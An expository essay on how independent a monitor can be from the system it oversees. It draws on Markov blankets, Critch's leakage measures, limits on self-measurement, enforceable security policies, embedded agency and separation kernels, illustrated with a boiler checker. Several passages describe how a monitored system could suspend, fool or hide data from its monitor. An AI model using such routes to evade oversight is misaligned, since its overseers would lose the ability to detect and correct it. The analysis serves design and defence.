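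An engineer who tested each copy separately could not distinguish the two designs, because a copy is wrong equally often in both. The engineer would have to compare the copies. When the water is too hot, both copies miss it one time in a hundred if they have separate supplies, but one time in ten if they share one, because the shared supply is a common cause of failure.

The amount of conditional mutual information is a poor measure of the danger. If the shared fault occurred one time in a thousand, I(S; M | B) would be only about 0.006 bits, yet a shared cause of that frequency accounted for about ten of every eleven joint failures in the earlier boiler calculation. Conditional mutual information can show that a path around the sensor exists, but an engineer has to work out separately what could pass along it.

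The result also depends on which variables are in the blanket. Let F record whether the supply has failed. Once B and F are known, neither copy gives any further information about the other, so I(S; M | B, F) = 0 and the boundary holds perfectly, even though the boiler hasn't changed. Adding a variable can also make the two devices appear linked, even if neither can affect the other. Suppose the blanket includes the fuel valve, which either device can close. Someone who sees that the valve is closed, and knows that the controller did not close it, can infer that the checker did, for the same reason that the power surge mattered to the burglar alarm.

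In a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl show that the current state of an organism's senses and muscles generally does not screen off its inside from the outside. In their example, a friend writes a telephone number on a piece of paper, and you memorise it and put the paper in a box. Your memory and the paper now share information that your present senses do not contain. Under mild assumptions, the whole history of the organism's sensing and acting does screen off the inside from the outside. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) had already proposed an alternative along these lines, called causal blankets. The same problem arises with the boiler. If the controller and the checker both store yesterday's temperatures, their memories will match in ways that today's reading cannot explain, and an engineer who ignored the history would wrongly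 report that information was leaking between them.

### Directed blankets and leakage

The blanket condition treats the two sides alike, but isolation depends on the direction of any influence. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch gives a definition that separates the two directions. He wanted to define the boundary of a living system, which for him could be anything from a cell to a nation.

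He divides the state of the world into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of the system, and the environment, E, is everything outside it. The boundary between them has a passive part, P, and an active part, A. The environment mainly controls P, which corresponds to perceptions, and the viscera mainly control A, which corresponds to actions. A living system must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going. A boiler's checker makes no such decisions, but the rest of the scheme fits it well. Its stored limit belongs to V, its incoming temperature reading to P and its signal to the fuel valve to A, while the controller is part of E.

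Critch measures leakage with two conditional mutual informations. With a prime marking the state at the next moment, they are:

- Infiltration: I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)
- Exfiltration: I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is the information the environment gives about the system's next internal state and next action, beyond what the system's present state, including everything it perceives, already gives. Exfiltration is the information the inside gives about the system's next perceptions and the environment's next state, beyond what the present environment and boundary already give. Critch combines the values over time, for example by taking their average or maximum. The boundary is perfect if infiltration and exfiltration are both zero.

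If the control program overwrites the number 200 in the checker's memory, infiltration rises, because the state of the control program helps predict a change in the checker that no input explains. A supply fault that is about to reset the checker has the same effect, since the supply is part of the environment too. Exfiltration rises if the control program can read the checker's memory directly. This would do little harm in a boiler, but it would matter if the monitored system could use what it learned to avoid detection. The scheme also handles the remembered telephone number, because infiltration treats the contents of V, including its memories, as known.

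Critch's measures depend on which histories one considers. A year of records with no power supply fault would show no infiltration from the supply, even on a chip where such a fault could reset both programs. An engineer therefore has to include histories in which the fault occurs, either by causing it in a test or by reasoning from the circuit diagram. This seriously limits what observing a monitor in normal use can establish about its separation.

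In the discussion that followed, Scott Garrabrant, whose own theory of agents resembles Critch's, objected to dividing the boundary into active and passive parts, because both sides or neither might control some parts of it. Critch suggested measuring how much each side controls a given feature and assigning it to the side with more control. This would be unhelpful for the boiler's shared fuel valve, because a simple count of use would assign the valve to the controller's side, although the checker depends on it in an emergency.

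### Whether blankets belong to the world

Markov blankets became popular in philosophy mainly through the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His free energy principle describes living things as systems that persist by keeping a statistical quantity low, which roughly means avoiding states surprising for that kind of organism. Friston and his followers treat the Markov blanket as the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, and often compare it to a cell membrane.

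Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this confuses a model with what it represents. They distinguish Pearl blankets, which belong to a statistical model, from Friston blankets, which supposedly belong to the organism itself. A scientist can use a Pearl blanket without believing that anything in the world corresponds to it. Believing in a Friston blanket requires assumptions, beyond the mathematics, about how the model relates to the world.

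Their main example is a simulation in which Friston let particles interact in a fluid. An analysis labelled the eight most densely connected particles as internal. The particles most directly connected to these formed the blanket, which surrounded them like a membrane in the resulting picture. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the analysis counted electrochemical forces but ignored mechanical ones, without explaining why. The method also had to label some particles as internal before it could find their blanket, and labelling different particles gives a different blanket. It therefore presupposes at least part of the distinction between inside and outside that it is supposed to reveal.

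In another of the commentaries, the philosopher Wanja Wiese replied that defenders of the free energy principle openly make further assumptions and do not claim to derive them from the mathematics. He thinks the principle is no worse off than the many theories of mind that also assume a boundary between a system and its environment without deriving it. This is a fair defence of theories that need a boundary as a starting point, but in making it Wiese concedes that the mathematics alone does not locate the boundary.

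Other critics went further than Bruineberg and colleagues. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) points out that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their own boundaries, and concludes that organisms do not have stable Markov blankets. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if one accepts Friston blankets, they do not achieve what supporters of the free energy principle expect of them. In *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues answered 35 commentaries and ended by criticizing the indiscriminate use of Markov blankets.

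The dispute is less of a problem for a machine than for an organism, because the engineer who built the boiler's checker knows which program it is and can label it as the inside before doing any statistics. The omission of forces from Friston's analysis is more relevant. A model of the boiler that leaves out the power supply may contain a perfect blanket while the real chip has none. The engineer can treat the blanket as a prediction that disturbing the control program should not change the checker if nothing in the blanket changes. Lowering the supply voltage would show whether the model had missed something.

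### Many blankets, and blankets that change

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thought a Markov blanket could settle where the mind ends. He placed the boundary at the sense receptors and at the places, mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's signals for movement arrive. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark replied that an organism has many nested blankets, from the molecules in its cells to the whole body. A person who puts on spectacles gains a new one, since the brain now receives its evidence through the lenses. None of these blankets is privileged, and a scientist should choose among them according to what needs explaining.

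Blankets also change over time. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, while the butterfly it becomes flies and drinks nectar, so no single arrangement of inside, boundary and outside lasts throughout its life. Clark concludes that a living thing is better understood as a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries than as an object with a fixed one. On this view, the answer to Hohwy's question about where the mind ends depends on what the answer will be used for.

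For a monitor, the purpose of drawing a boundary narrows the choice of where to draw it. A blanket around only the checking program is too small to show whether the boiler's checker will work when the controller fails, because it leaves out the thermometer and the power supply. Updating the program or adding a wire may also change the boundary, and an earlier analysis may no longer apply.

### Agents that move

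Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, objected in 2023 that no Markov blanket could follow an agent through the world, an argument he credited to Sam Eisenstat. In a model with one variable for each small region of space at each moment, a blanket is a fixed set of variables. It can surround a stone, or an object whose path is known in advance. But a grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket that covers only the left-hand path misses the grasshopper if it jumps right, and one that covers both paths always includes regions the grasshopper doesn't occupy.

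Someone could avoid the difficulty by giving the model a variable for the grasshopper, wherever it is. Demski replied that whoever built such a model would already have decided what the grasshopper is, and so would not need a Markov blanket to find it.

Demski changed his mind after the reply that a blanket can be any quantity calculated from the state of the world, and need not be a set of the model's original variables. One example is "the temperature of the grasshopper's skin", whose value comes from different regions depending on where the grasshopper has jumped. Knowing this temperature does not reveal where the skin is. Demski accepted that his argument had wrongly assumed that blankets must correspond neatly to a causal model. But he pointed out that dropping this assumption creates a problem for Critch's scheme, which needs to distinguish perceptions from actions. It is hard to recover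 the direction of cause and effect from quantities that have no clear place in a causal model.

Computer programs can also move. An operating system may load the checker into one part of memory today and another tomorrow, so a fixed list of memory locations would not mark its boundary for long. An engineer could instead define the checker as whatever memory the operating system currently assigns to it. That definition follows the checker as it moves, but it depends on a table that another program maintains, and an error in the table could give the control program access to the checker's memory.

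### A boundary without protection

A monitor can fail completely even when a perfect Markov blanket separates it from the system it oversees. In the example with separate power supplies, I(S; M | B) stays at zero even if the shared sensor sticks at 0 and misleads both the controller and the checker. Such a blanket therefore does not make the checker's evidence independent of the controller's.

A boundary also doesn't keep the monitored system from disabling the monitor. Critch recognises that something may cross a boundary without violating it, as when two single-celled organisms open up to each other to exchange DNA. A monitor can be open in a more dangerous way. Suppose the maintenance wire ends at an input that the checker's maker provided for the purpose. The wire is then part of the passive boundary, and a signal on it counts as input to the checker. When the controller sends the signal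 to suspend it, the checker responds exactly as its present state and input would predict. Infiltration therefore stays at zero, even though the checker has been suspended and the water heats past 200 °F.

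## What a part can know about the whole that contains it

Removing the maintenance wire would stop the controller from suspending the boiler's checker, but it would not give the checker any more information about the boiler. Any monitor inside a larger system has limited information about that system. Better sensors and wiring can ease this limit, but part of it would remain because the monitor has fewer possible states than the whole system and so cannot represent each of the system's states separately.

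### Eight states and two readings

Suppose a machine consists of three bits, one of which is its monitor. The machine has eight possible states, but the monitor has only two readings. Each reading fits four states of the machine, so the reading alone cannot determine which of the four the machine is in.

In general, if *k* of a machine's *n* bits belong to the monitor, each reading is consistent with 2^(*n*−*k*) states of the machine. Assigning a second of the three bits to the monitor reduces that number from four to two. Adding a new bit to the monitor instead doubles its possible readings to four, but it also doubles the machine's states to sixteen, so each reading is still consistent with four. A reading identifies a single state only if the monitor includes every bit of the machine, which leaves nothing else to monitor.

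This count assumes that the bits can vary independently. If the wiring kept all three bits equal, the machine would have only two possible states, and the monitor could distinguish them. But faults break such links. In a two-bit machine whose monitor is supposed to copy the other bit, the monitor has room to record everything else about the machine, yet a reading of 0 fits both a correct copy of a 0 and a failed copy of a 1. Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky (2021), in *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics*, make the same point about measuring devices in general. Even if a device has enough capacity to record the rest of a system, its state alone cannot show that the record matches.

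### Breuer's theorem

The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer gave this limit a general form. As Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, and whether the system develops deterministically or partly by chance. An observer in this sense can be any measuring device. Mayburov (2012), in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements*, sets out the reasoning, which has these main steps:

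1. Treat the observer and the object it measures as one whole. After the measurement, the whole is in some state *s*.
2. Let *r*(*s*) be the state of the observer when the whole is in state *s*. This step discards everything outside the observer.
3. The observer has only its own state to go on, so it must work backwards from *r*(*s*) to *s*.
4. If two different states of the whole, *s* and *s*′, have *r*(*s*) = *r*(*s*′), the observer works backwards from the same starting point in both cases and cannot distinguish them.
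5. Because the observer is only part of the whole, at least one such pair exists.

The last step contains the main assumption. It excludes cases where the state of the part determines the state of the whole, as in the machine whose three bits always agree.

In quantum theory, physicists disagree about what to put in place of *r*(*s*). An observer and an object can become entangled, meaning that their joint state does not split into a separate state for each. Breuer gave the observer the standard averaged description, which correctly predicts the statistics of measurements on the observer alone. Mayburov argues that in each measurement the observer ends up at random in one of several definite states. On both views, different joint states can leave the observer in the same condition, so the limit still holds.

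Enlarging the observing part does not remove this limit either. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) proves that such a component can never completely represent the whole system, whatever powers of observation, representation or control are added to it. The extra bit in the three-bit machine failed for a simple version of the same reason. The paper also concludes that a system cannot, in general, test its model of itself by experiment.

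### A yes-or-no question about oneself

Breuer's limit concerns the whole state, so a monitor might avoid it by answering only narrower questions. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (2005), the physicist Sven Aerts argued that there is at least one narrower question an observer also cannot answer, which is whether it is observing correctly. His argument concerns properties for which a test has a predetermined yes-or-no answer. He calls an observer perfect for such a property if its answer is right whatever state the observed system is in. An indicator stuck at "yes" would not be perfect, even if it were right half the time.

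Aerts also requires a perfect observer to be able to test for the opposite property, with the two answers swapped. He reasons that a "yes" is worthless if the observer would have said "yes" in the opposite case too.

Suppose that an observer is perfect for some property of its own. Its perfection is then another property with a predetermined answer. If the observer is perfect for that property as well, the swapping requirement gives it a state in which it correctly reports that it is not perfect. But a perfect observer gives correct reports, so the answer should have been that it is perfect. This contradiction shows that the observer cannot perfectly observe its own perfection, and therefore cannot perfectly observe its own state.

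Aerts compares the result to the liar paradox, in which someone says "this sentence is false". The proof depends heavily on the swapping requirement, since nothing else guarantees that the problematic state exists. The result has almost no effect on ordinary observation. An observer can still be right about many properties with high probability, but it cannot establish for itself that it was perfect.

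A second observer could establish this about the first, but would face the same question about itself. Aerts likens this to formal systems in mathematics, where a stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent but cannot settle its own consistency. The resulting regress of monitors is less of a problem when checking a boiler. A technician can test the high-limit switch with a separate thermometer without first proving that the thermometer is perfect, as long as the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way at the same time.

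A program can describe itself more easily than it can observe itself. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses a standard theorem about computation to show that some program prints its own complete description whatever input it receives. Its construction guarantees this output without any self-inspection, so it would be little help in detecting a fault that had just changed a number in memory. Even a complete description would not let the program predict everything it will do, since no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

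Svozil gives a physical reason why looking is harder. A device that measures part of itself disturbs the state it is measuring. Classical physics sets no lower limit on this disturbance. For example, a very light pendulum used to observe a very heavy one hardly affects its swing. In quantum physics, the observer and the observed must exchange at least one indivisible unit, so some disturbance always remains. That minimum is far too small to matter for anything the size of a boiler.

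### What a monitor needs to distinguish

Few monitors need to know the whole state of the system they oversee. Muciño and colleagues doubt that Breuer's theorem has clear practical consequences, because they see no reason to expect a device's own state to reveal everything about a system that includes the device. The boiler's checker only has to determine whether the water is above 200 °F, so it can ignore the positions of individual molecules.

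The counting argument shows what such a monitor does need. Let *q*(*s*) be the correct answer to its question when the whole is in state *s*. The monitor can always answer correctly if

*r*(*s*) = *r*(*s*′) implies *q*(*s*) = *q*(*s*′).

A monitor can answer a question about the system only if any two states it cannot tell apart have the same answer. Suppose the three-bit machine is in danger only when both bits outside the monitor are 1. A monitor bit that turns to 1 in exactly that case is enough, even though it cannot tell the three safe combinations apart.

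The condition holds only while the monitor bit follows the other two. If that link can break, the monitor can also read 0 in a dangerous state. A monitor with a narrow job therefore doesn't need to observe everything, but confidence that it still tracks the system has to come from something else, such as the technician's test.

### What watching a program can enforce

A monitor that observes every step of a program as it runs still cannot observe the steps the program has yet to take, and this limits the rules it can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider precisely described the rules that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a running program. This mechanism checks each relevant step and halts the program before a step that would break the rule.

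All of these rules are safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, after which no continuation can make the run comply. Basin and colleagues (2012) restate Schneider's result as two conditions. The sequence of actions in a run alone must determine whether the run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a run that complies.

*Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, gives examples of rules a monitor can and cannot enforce. A monitor can enforce "Do not send a message after reading file F" by recording whether the program has read the file and, if it has, blocking the next attempt to send. It cannot enforce "Every request is serviced" in this way. However long a request has waited, the program might still answer it, so the monitor could never rightly halt the program for breaking the rule.

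Adding a deadline changes this. If the program must answer every request within a minute, a violation happens at a definite moment, so the monitor can detect it. But the monitor cannot prevent the violation by halting the program, because that would neither produce the missing answer nor stop the minute from running out. Similarly, the boiler's checker can cut off the fuel but cannot directly stop the water from getting hotter, and heat already in the metal may keep raising the temperature for a while. A limit of 200 °F allows for this by leaving a margin of twelve degrees below the boiling point.

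Some rules can be checked only by comparing many runs. The slides give the example that one variable's value must not be correlated with another's. A single run contains only one history of both values, so it cannot show a correlation. Isolation is partly a rule of this kind, since Critch's measure of infiltration also compares many possible histories. A monitor watching one run therefore cannot enforce "the control program has no influence on the checker" as it stands. The monitor could enforce the stricter rule that the control program never writes to the checker's memory, which is a safety property, but it would miss influence that travels through the power supply.

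Schneider's result also assumes some separation. According to the slides, the mechanism must gain control at every relevant event and be safe from subversion. On a shared chip, a designer has to ensure both before the theorem is useful.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* shows that enforcement monitors that can suppress or insert actions, as well as halt a program, can enforce every rule that Schneider's monitors can, and more. For example, a monitor might answer a request that the program has left unanswered. But it would then need information about what counts as a proper answer, and it would be doing part of the program's job.

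### How much of a model a regulator needs

In their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued, roughly, that to control a system well, a regulator must behave like a simplified version of it. They concluded that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model of the system.

Critics usually object that Conant and Ashby's proof shows less than the title of their paper states. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, so others can regulate equally well without being models. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, also reports criticism that "model" and "good" are loosely defined.

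Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle. Suppose a controller perfectly cancels a class of disturbances in a linear system, and keeps doing so when the system's details vary slightly. Under certain conditions, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. To cancel a steady hum, for instance, it must contain something that can oscillate at the same frequency. No equally general result is known for nonlinear systems. The principle also requires a model only of the disturbance, which may be far simpler than the system the controller regulates.

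Virgo and colleagues instead ask when an outside observer can interpret a regulator as having a model. A small version of the boiler shows how their theorem works. Suppose the water has four temperature levels: cold, warm, hot and boiling. Each minute, the burner heats the water by one level if a switch is closed, and the water cools by one level if the switch is open. After each change, the switch opens if the water is hot or boiling and closes otherwise. The aim is to keep the water from ever boiling.

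If the switch starts closed with cold water, the water becomes warm and then hot. The switch opens, the water falls back to warm, and the switch closes again. The whole system stays forever within three combinations:

*R* = {(closed, cold), (closed, warm), (open, hot)}.

Virgo and colleagues call a set like *R* a regulating set. It must contain at least one combination, every combination in it must meet the aim, and the system must never leave it once inside. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

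An observer can now read beliefs off the set. For each state *x* of the switch, define

*ψ*(*x*) = all water levels *y* such that (*x*, *y*) is in *R*.

This gives *ψ*(closed) = {cold, warm} and *ψ*(open) = {hot}. The observer interprets a closed switch as believing that the water is cold or warm, and an open one as believing that it is hot. These beliefs also update consistently. If the water's temperature is among those *ψ* assigns to the switch's state, the combination of temperature and state is in *R*. The next combination is then in *R* too, so the new temperature is among those *ψ* assigns to the switch's new state. The theorem extends this to every good regulator in a deterministic world that changes in discrete steps. The converse also holds, so consistent beliefs of this kind give a regulating set.

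The model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues consider a doorstop, which holds a door open without sensing anything or changing its state. An observer can interpret it as believing, correctly and permanently, that the door is in a position where it will stay open. Such an interpretation is much more informative when applied to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, because the detective's beliefs respond to evidence. The theorem shows that an observer can attribute a model to any good regulator, which is weaker than showing that the regulator must contain one. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice that a designer must always start with a model.

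Their theorem covers regulators that control their own internal state as well as those that control something outside. In both cases, the observer attributes to the regulator a model of its environment, so even successful self-regulation need not involve a self-model. The observer also has to decide what counts as the agent and what it is trying to do. Like a Markov blanket, the theorem starts from a division between inside and outside that somebody has already chosen.

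Ruffini measures the amount of model a regulator contains, using the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a thing. Write *K*(*W*) for this length, in bits, when the thing is the world that the regulator acts on, and *K*(*R*) when it is the regulator itself, with *R* now standing for the regulator's program. The information they share is

*M* = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*),

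which is the number of bits saved by describing the two together. A regulator counts as good if the world's output has a shorter description with the regulator switched on than with it off. Call the difference *Δ*. A well-regulated boiler gives a monotonous temperature record, for example, and a monotonous record has a short description.

Ruffini assumes in advance that each extra bit in a program's length halves its probability. He then proves that, given the observed output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(*M*−*Δ*). If *M* is ten bits less than *Δ*, this bound is about a thousand times smaller than if they were equal. A large improvement therefore counts against explanations in which the regulator and the world have little in common. An engineer would have to estimate the lengths with a compression program, because no algorithm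 can compute *K* exactly for every input.

Information shared between a monitor and a controller does not show how the monitor came to have it. A checker built by copying the controller's settings would share information with the controller, and so would a checker whose designer had studied the controller's faults independently, but only the second has evidential independence. Catching faults can also require much less knowledge than regulating well. A boiler's high-limit switch, for example, only has to react when the temperature passes a set limit, and its simplicity is one reason to trust it.

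### Agents inside their world

A more ambitious monitor might have to reason about a system that includes itself and predict the effects of its own interventions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kinds of parts, so she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of all of it, and events in it can change how she thinks.

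Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. Embedded agents also lack well-defined channels for input and output, and they can reason about and improve themselves. A checker in its own box, with one thermometer and one switch, is nearly in Alexei's position. It is more like Emmy on the shared chip, where a voltage dip can disrupt it.

Reasoning about oneself can go wrong even when every step is valid. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent can take either five dollars or ten, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the five would pay more. If the program finds one, the agent takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

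If the agent found a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets five, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing", it would take the five. The statement would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent would not have taken the ten. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, it finds the proof and takes the five dollars. The high-limit switch cannot make this kind of mistake because it does not reason about what it will do.

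The standard mathematical model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, an idealised learner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives each program a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits. It discards programs that conflict with what it has observed and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

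*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies what happens when an AIXI agent treats its own actions as part of the world it has to predict. This version of the agent, joint AIXI, assumes that a single process generates both its actions and its percepts, which are the observations and rewards it receives. Its real actions come from a calculation too powerful to be among its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter allow for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

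Joint AIXI can fail to learn an extremely simple environment, in which each percept merely repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on the right answer. The failure depends on its probabilities adding up to less than one, which can happen because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. If it rescales them to add up to one, it eventually learns to predict any computable environment that involves no chance. It is not known whether this extends to environments with chance. It is also not known whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that mislead it, since the proof of failure lets an adversary choose them.

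Other versions of AIXI separate the agent from its world less sharply. Reflective AIXI gives the programs it considers access to a special source of answers, called a reflective oracle, so that its hypotheses can include an agent like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing time, which no physical monitor has. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as its environment, and learns about both.

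Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed the most extreme model in 2012. In it, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, much as the monitor was one bit of the three-bit machine. Wyeth and Hutter think this model may capture every problem of being embedded, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be useful. For instance, it does not assume that anything prevents the rest of the machine from overwriting the agent's bits. The boiler's checking program could be overwritten in the same way unless the chip restricts which programs can write to which parts of memory.

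## Protecting a monitor that runs on the same hardware

In an ordinary computer, instructions and data occupy the same memory, so a program that can write anywhere in memory can change any other program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), which the consultant James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force, explains why this hardly mattered at first. Early machines served one user at a time, so operators could run secret work separately. From the mid-1960s, manufacturers offered machines that kept several users' programs in memory together. To keep the users apart, these machines relied on an operating system, the program that manages the computer for all other programs.

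The operating systems gave some protection against faulty programs, but almost none against deliberate attack. An attacker who can write programs has an unusual advantage because the program that protects everyone else's data runs on the same machine. An intruder who rewrites the boiler's control program gains the same advantage over the checking program.

### Three requirements for a reference monitor

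In the study's first volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), Anderson proposed building secure systems around a reference monitor. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device, and allows only what a list of permissions authorises. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. On the boiler's chip, the control program's row would let it read the thermometer and operate the fuel valve, but its entry for the checker's limit would be blank, so it could not access the limit. A reference monitor is an enforcement monitor, and it applies the kind of rules that Schneider later showed a monitor can enforce.

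Anderson required the hardware and software that do the checking to be tamper-proof. If the control program could edit the table, it could give itself permission to change the limit, and the mechanism would then approve the change.

The mechanism must also check every access. A program that can skip the checks can do anything they would have prevented, so Anderson counts it as part of the security mechanism and holds it to the same standards. For example, a maintenance program with unrestricted access to the boiler chip's memory would have to be as secure as the mechanism.

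Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements. Trying to break into a system cannot replace this analysis. "Tiger teams" of the period tested security this way, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that a failed attempt would have shown very little, since the result depends so much on the team's skill.

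The HIS 635, a commercial computer running the GCOS III operating system, failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with this restriction suspended, so some accesses escaped the check. If the operating system is itself counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse fully, and several teams had already broken into it.

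The concept assumes that the computer has correctly identified its users, that nobody can physically interfere with it, and that the hardware works properly. It also doesn't protect against the people who build the mechanism. A programmer could hide a "trap door" in the mechanism and later use it to suspend the checks, so Anderson wanted only staff with security clearance to write the critical parts.

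### Processor modes and memory maps

Two hardware features make it practical to check every access without slowing the computer too much. One is that the processor can run software in either a privileged mode or an ordinary mode. Privileged software can use every instruction, including those that control memory and devices. If ordinary software tries to use an instruction that controls memory or devices, the processor stops it and passes control to the privileged software.

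The other feature is a memory map, which translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations. A program has no way to refer to a location that its map leaves out. On a boiler chip with both features, the protection would work like this:

1. When the chip starts, a small supervisor program runs in privileged mode. It prepares a map for each of the other two programs and leaves the checker's memory out of the control program's map.
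2. The supervisor loads the control program's map, switches the processor to ordinary mode and starts the control program.
3. If the control program tries to write to an address outside its map, the processor stops it and returns control to the supervisor. The same happens if it tries to change the map.
4. After a fixed time, a timer interrupts the control program. The supervisor records where it had got to, loads the checker's map and runs the checker.

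The control program can no longer overwrite the number 200, even though the number is still in the same memory chip as the program's data. The supervisor can still overwrite it, so the supervisor and the hardware that enforces the maps belong to the chip's trusted computing base, all the components whose faults could undermine the security of the whole system.

### One machine that behaves like several

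Designers of secure computers in the 1970s put their protection software in a security kernel, and many wanted this kernel to impose one set of rules on everything else. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued that the kernel should not have this job. Under military rules, a program working with highly secret data may not alter less secret files, because it could leak secrets through them. A program that prints everyone's files must be able to read the most secret ones, but the rules then forbid it to delete a less secret file after printing it. Designers got round this by allowing certain trusted programs to break the rules. Each exception enlarged the trusted computing base, and nobody knew what they had to prove about the kernel and the trusted programs together.

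Rushby suggested starting from a design in which every component has its own computer and the only links are wires the designer has chosen. A separation kernel then recreates this arrangement on one processor, so that no component can detect that it is sharing. The security rules don't need to be built into the kernel, because particular components enforce them, just as they would on separate machines.

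One of his examples, a device that encrypts messages on their way from a computer to a network, contains a monitor. A "red" component handles the unencrypted messages, and a "black" component deals with the network. Red sends messages to black through an encryption unit, but the two also have to exchange some routine information unencrypted, over a bypass. The software in red is too large and complex to verify, so a small program called a censor checks that whatever crosses the bypass looks like routine information. Red could still hide a little data there, but a fairly simple censor can reduce the amount to an acceptable level. The censor is useful only if red has no other route to black, which the kernel has to guarantee.

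Rushby proposed cutting the permitted routes between programs first, then proving that no others remain. Two programs on one machine communicate through something they can both use, such as a memory location *X* that one writes and the other reads. An analyst can cut this link by replacing *X* with two locations, one for each program. If the two programs are then completely isolated, *X* must have been their only connection.

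Rushby defined complete isolation precisely. Let *s* be the state of the whole boiler chip, *c*(*s*) the part that the control program can observe, and *m*(*s*) the part that the checking program can observe. Suppose that an instruction carried out for the control program changes the state from *s* to *s*′. Two equations must hold:

*c*(*s*′) = *f*(*c*(*s*))

*m*(*s*′) = *m*(*s*)

Here *f* is the effect the instruction would have if the control program had a machine to itself. The first equation means that the control program cannot detect that it is sharing. The second means that the instruction does not change the state visible to the checking program, so an instruction that overwrote the checking program's limit would violate it. The same conditions apply with the roles reversed, and four more cover attached devices and the choice of the next instruction.

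Isolation in this sense resembles zero infiltration in Critch's scheme. But Rushby's conditions must hold for every possible state, so a proof that they hold also covers states that might never appear in a year of records. The proof still covers only what the model includes, so it doesn't cover the power supply, which Rushby's model leaves out.

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Britain had already built a separation kernel that occupied only about 5,000 words of memory, partly because its designers left so much out. Each program had a fixed area of memory. Devices could not write directly to memory, because this would have bypassed the memory map. The kernel also let each program decide when to give up the processor.

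This last simplification would be dangerous in a boiler. If the control program got stuck in an endless loop with the burner on, the checker would never run again, yet *m*(*s*′) = *m*(*s*) would hold at every step. Rushby treated this as a reliability problem rather than a security one, which was reasonable for a device meant mainly to protect secrets. A safety monitor has to get processor time, so its supervisor needs a timer. The draft revision of standard 61508 calls this "temporal" independence and lists it separately from "spatial" independence.

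A separation kernel also reproduces any mistakes in the design it imitates. If the designer includes the boiler's maintenance wire among the permitted links, the kernel will reliably deliver the signal that suspends the checker.

### Inside the host, on the network or beneath both

A hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, also divides one computer into several. Each virtual machine behaves like a complete computer, so it can run an ordinary operating system, called the guest. The hypervisor runs in the processor's most privileged mode and the guest in a less privileged one. When the guest tries to control the hardware, the processor switches to the hypervisor, which performs an equivalent operation on that virtual machine alone. The hypervisor also controls the real memory map and gives each virtual machine different physical memory.

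*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes using a hypervisor to protect an intrusion detector, a monitor that looks for signs of a break-in. An intruder can defeat a detector by disguising the break-in or by attacking the detector itself. Greater visibility into the monitored system makes a break-in harder to disguise, but designers had usually increased visibility by moving the detector closer to that system, where an intruder could attack it more easily.

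A detector inside the monitored computer, or host, can examine its files, programs and memory. But an intruder who takes over the operating system can hide things from the detector or make it give false reports. Moving the detector into the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, helps only a little. For example, a kernel can mark its own code as read-only, but any other code running with the same privileges can remove the mark. The mark therefore prevents accidental changes but doesn't stop an intruder who has reached the kernel.

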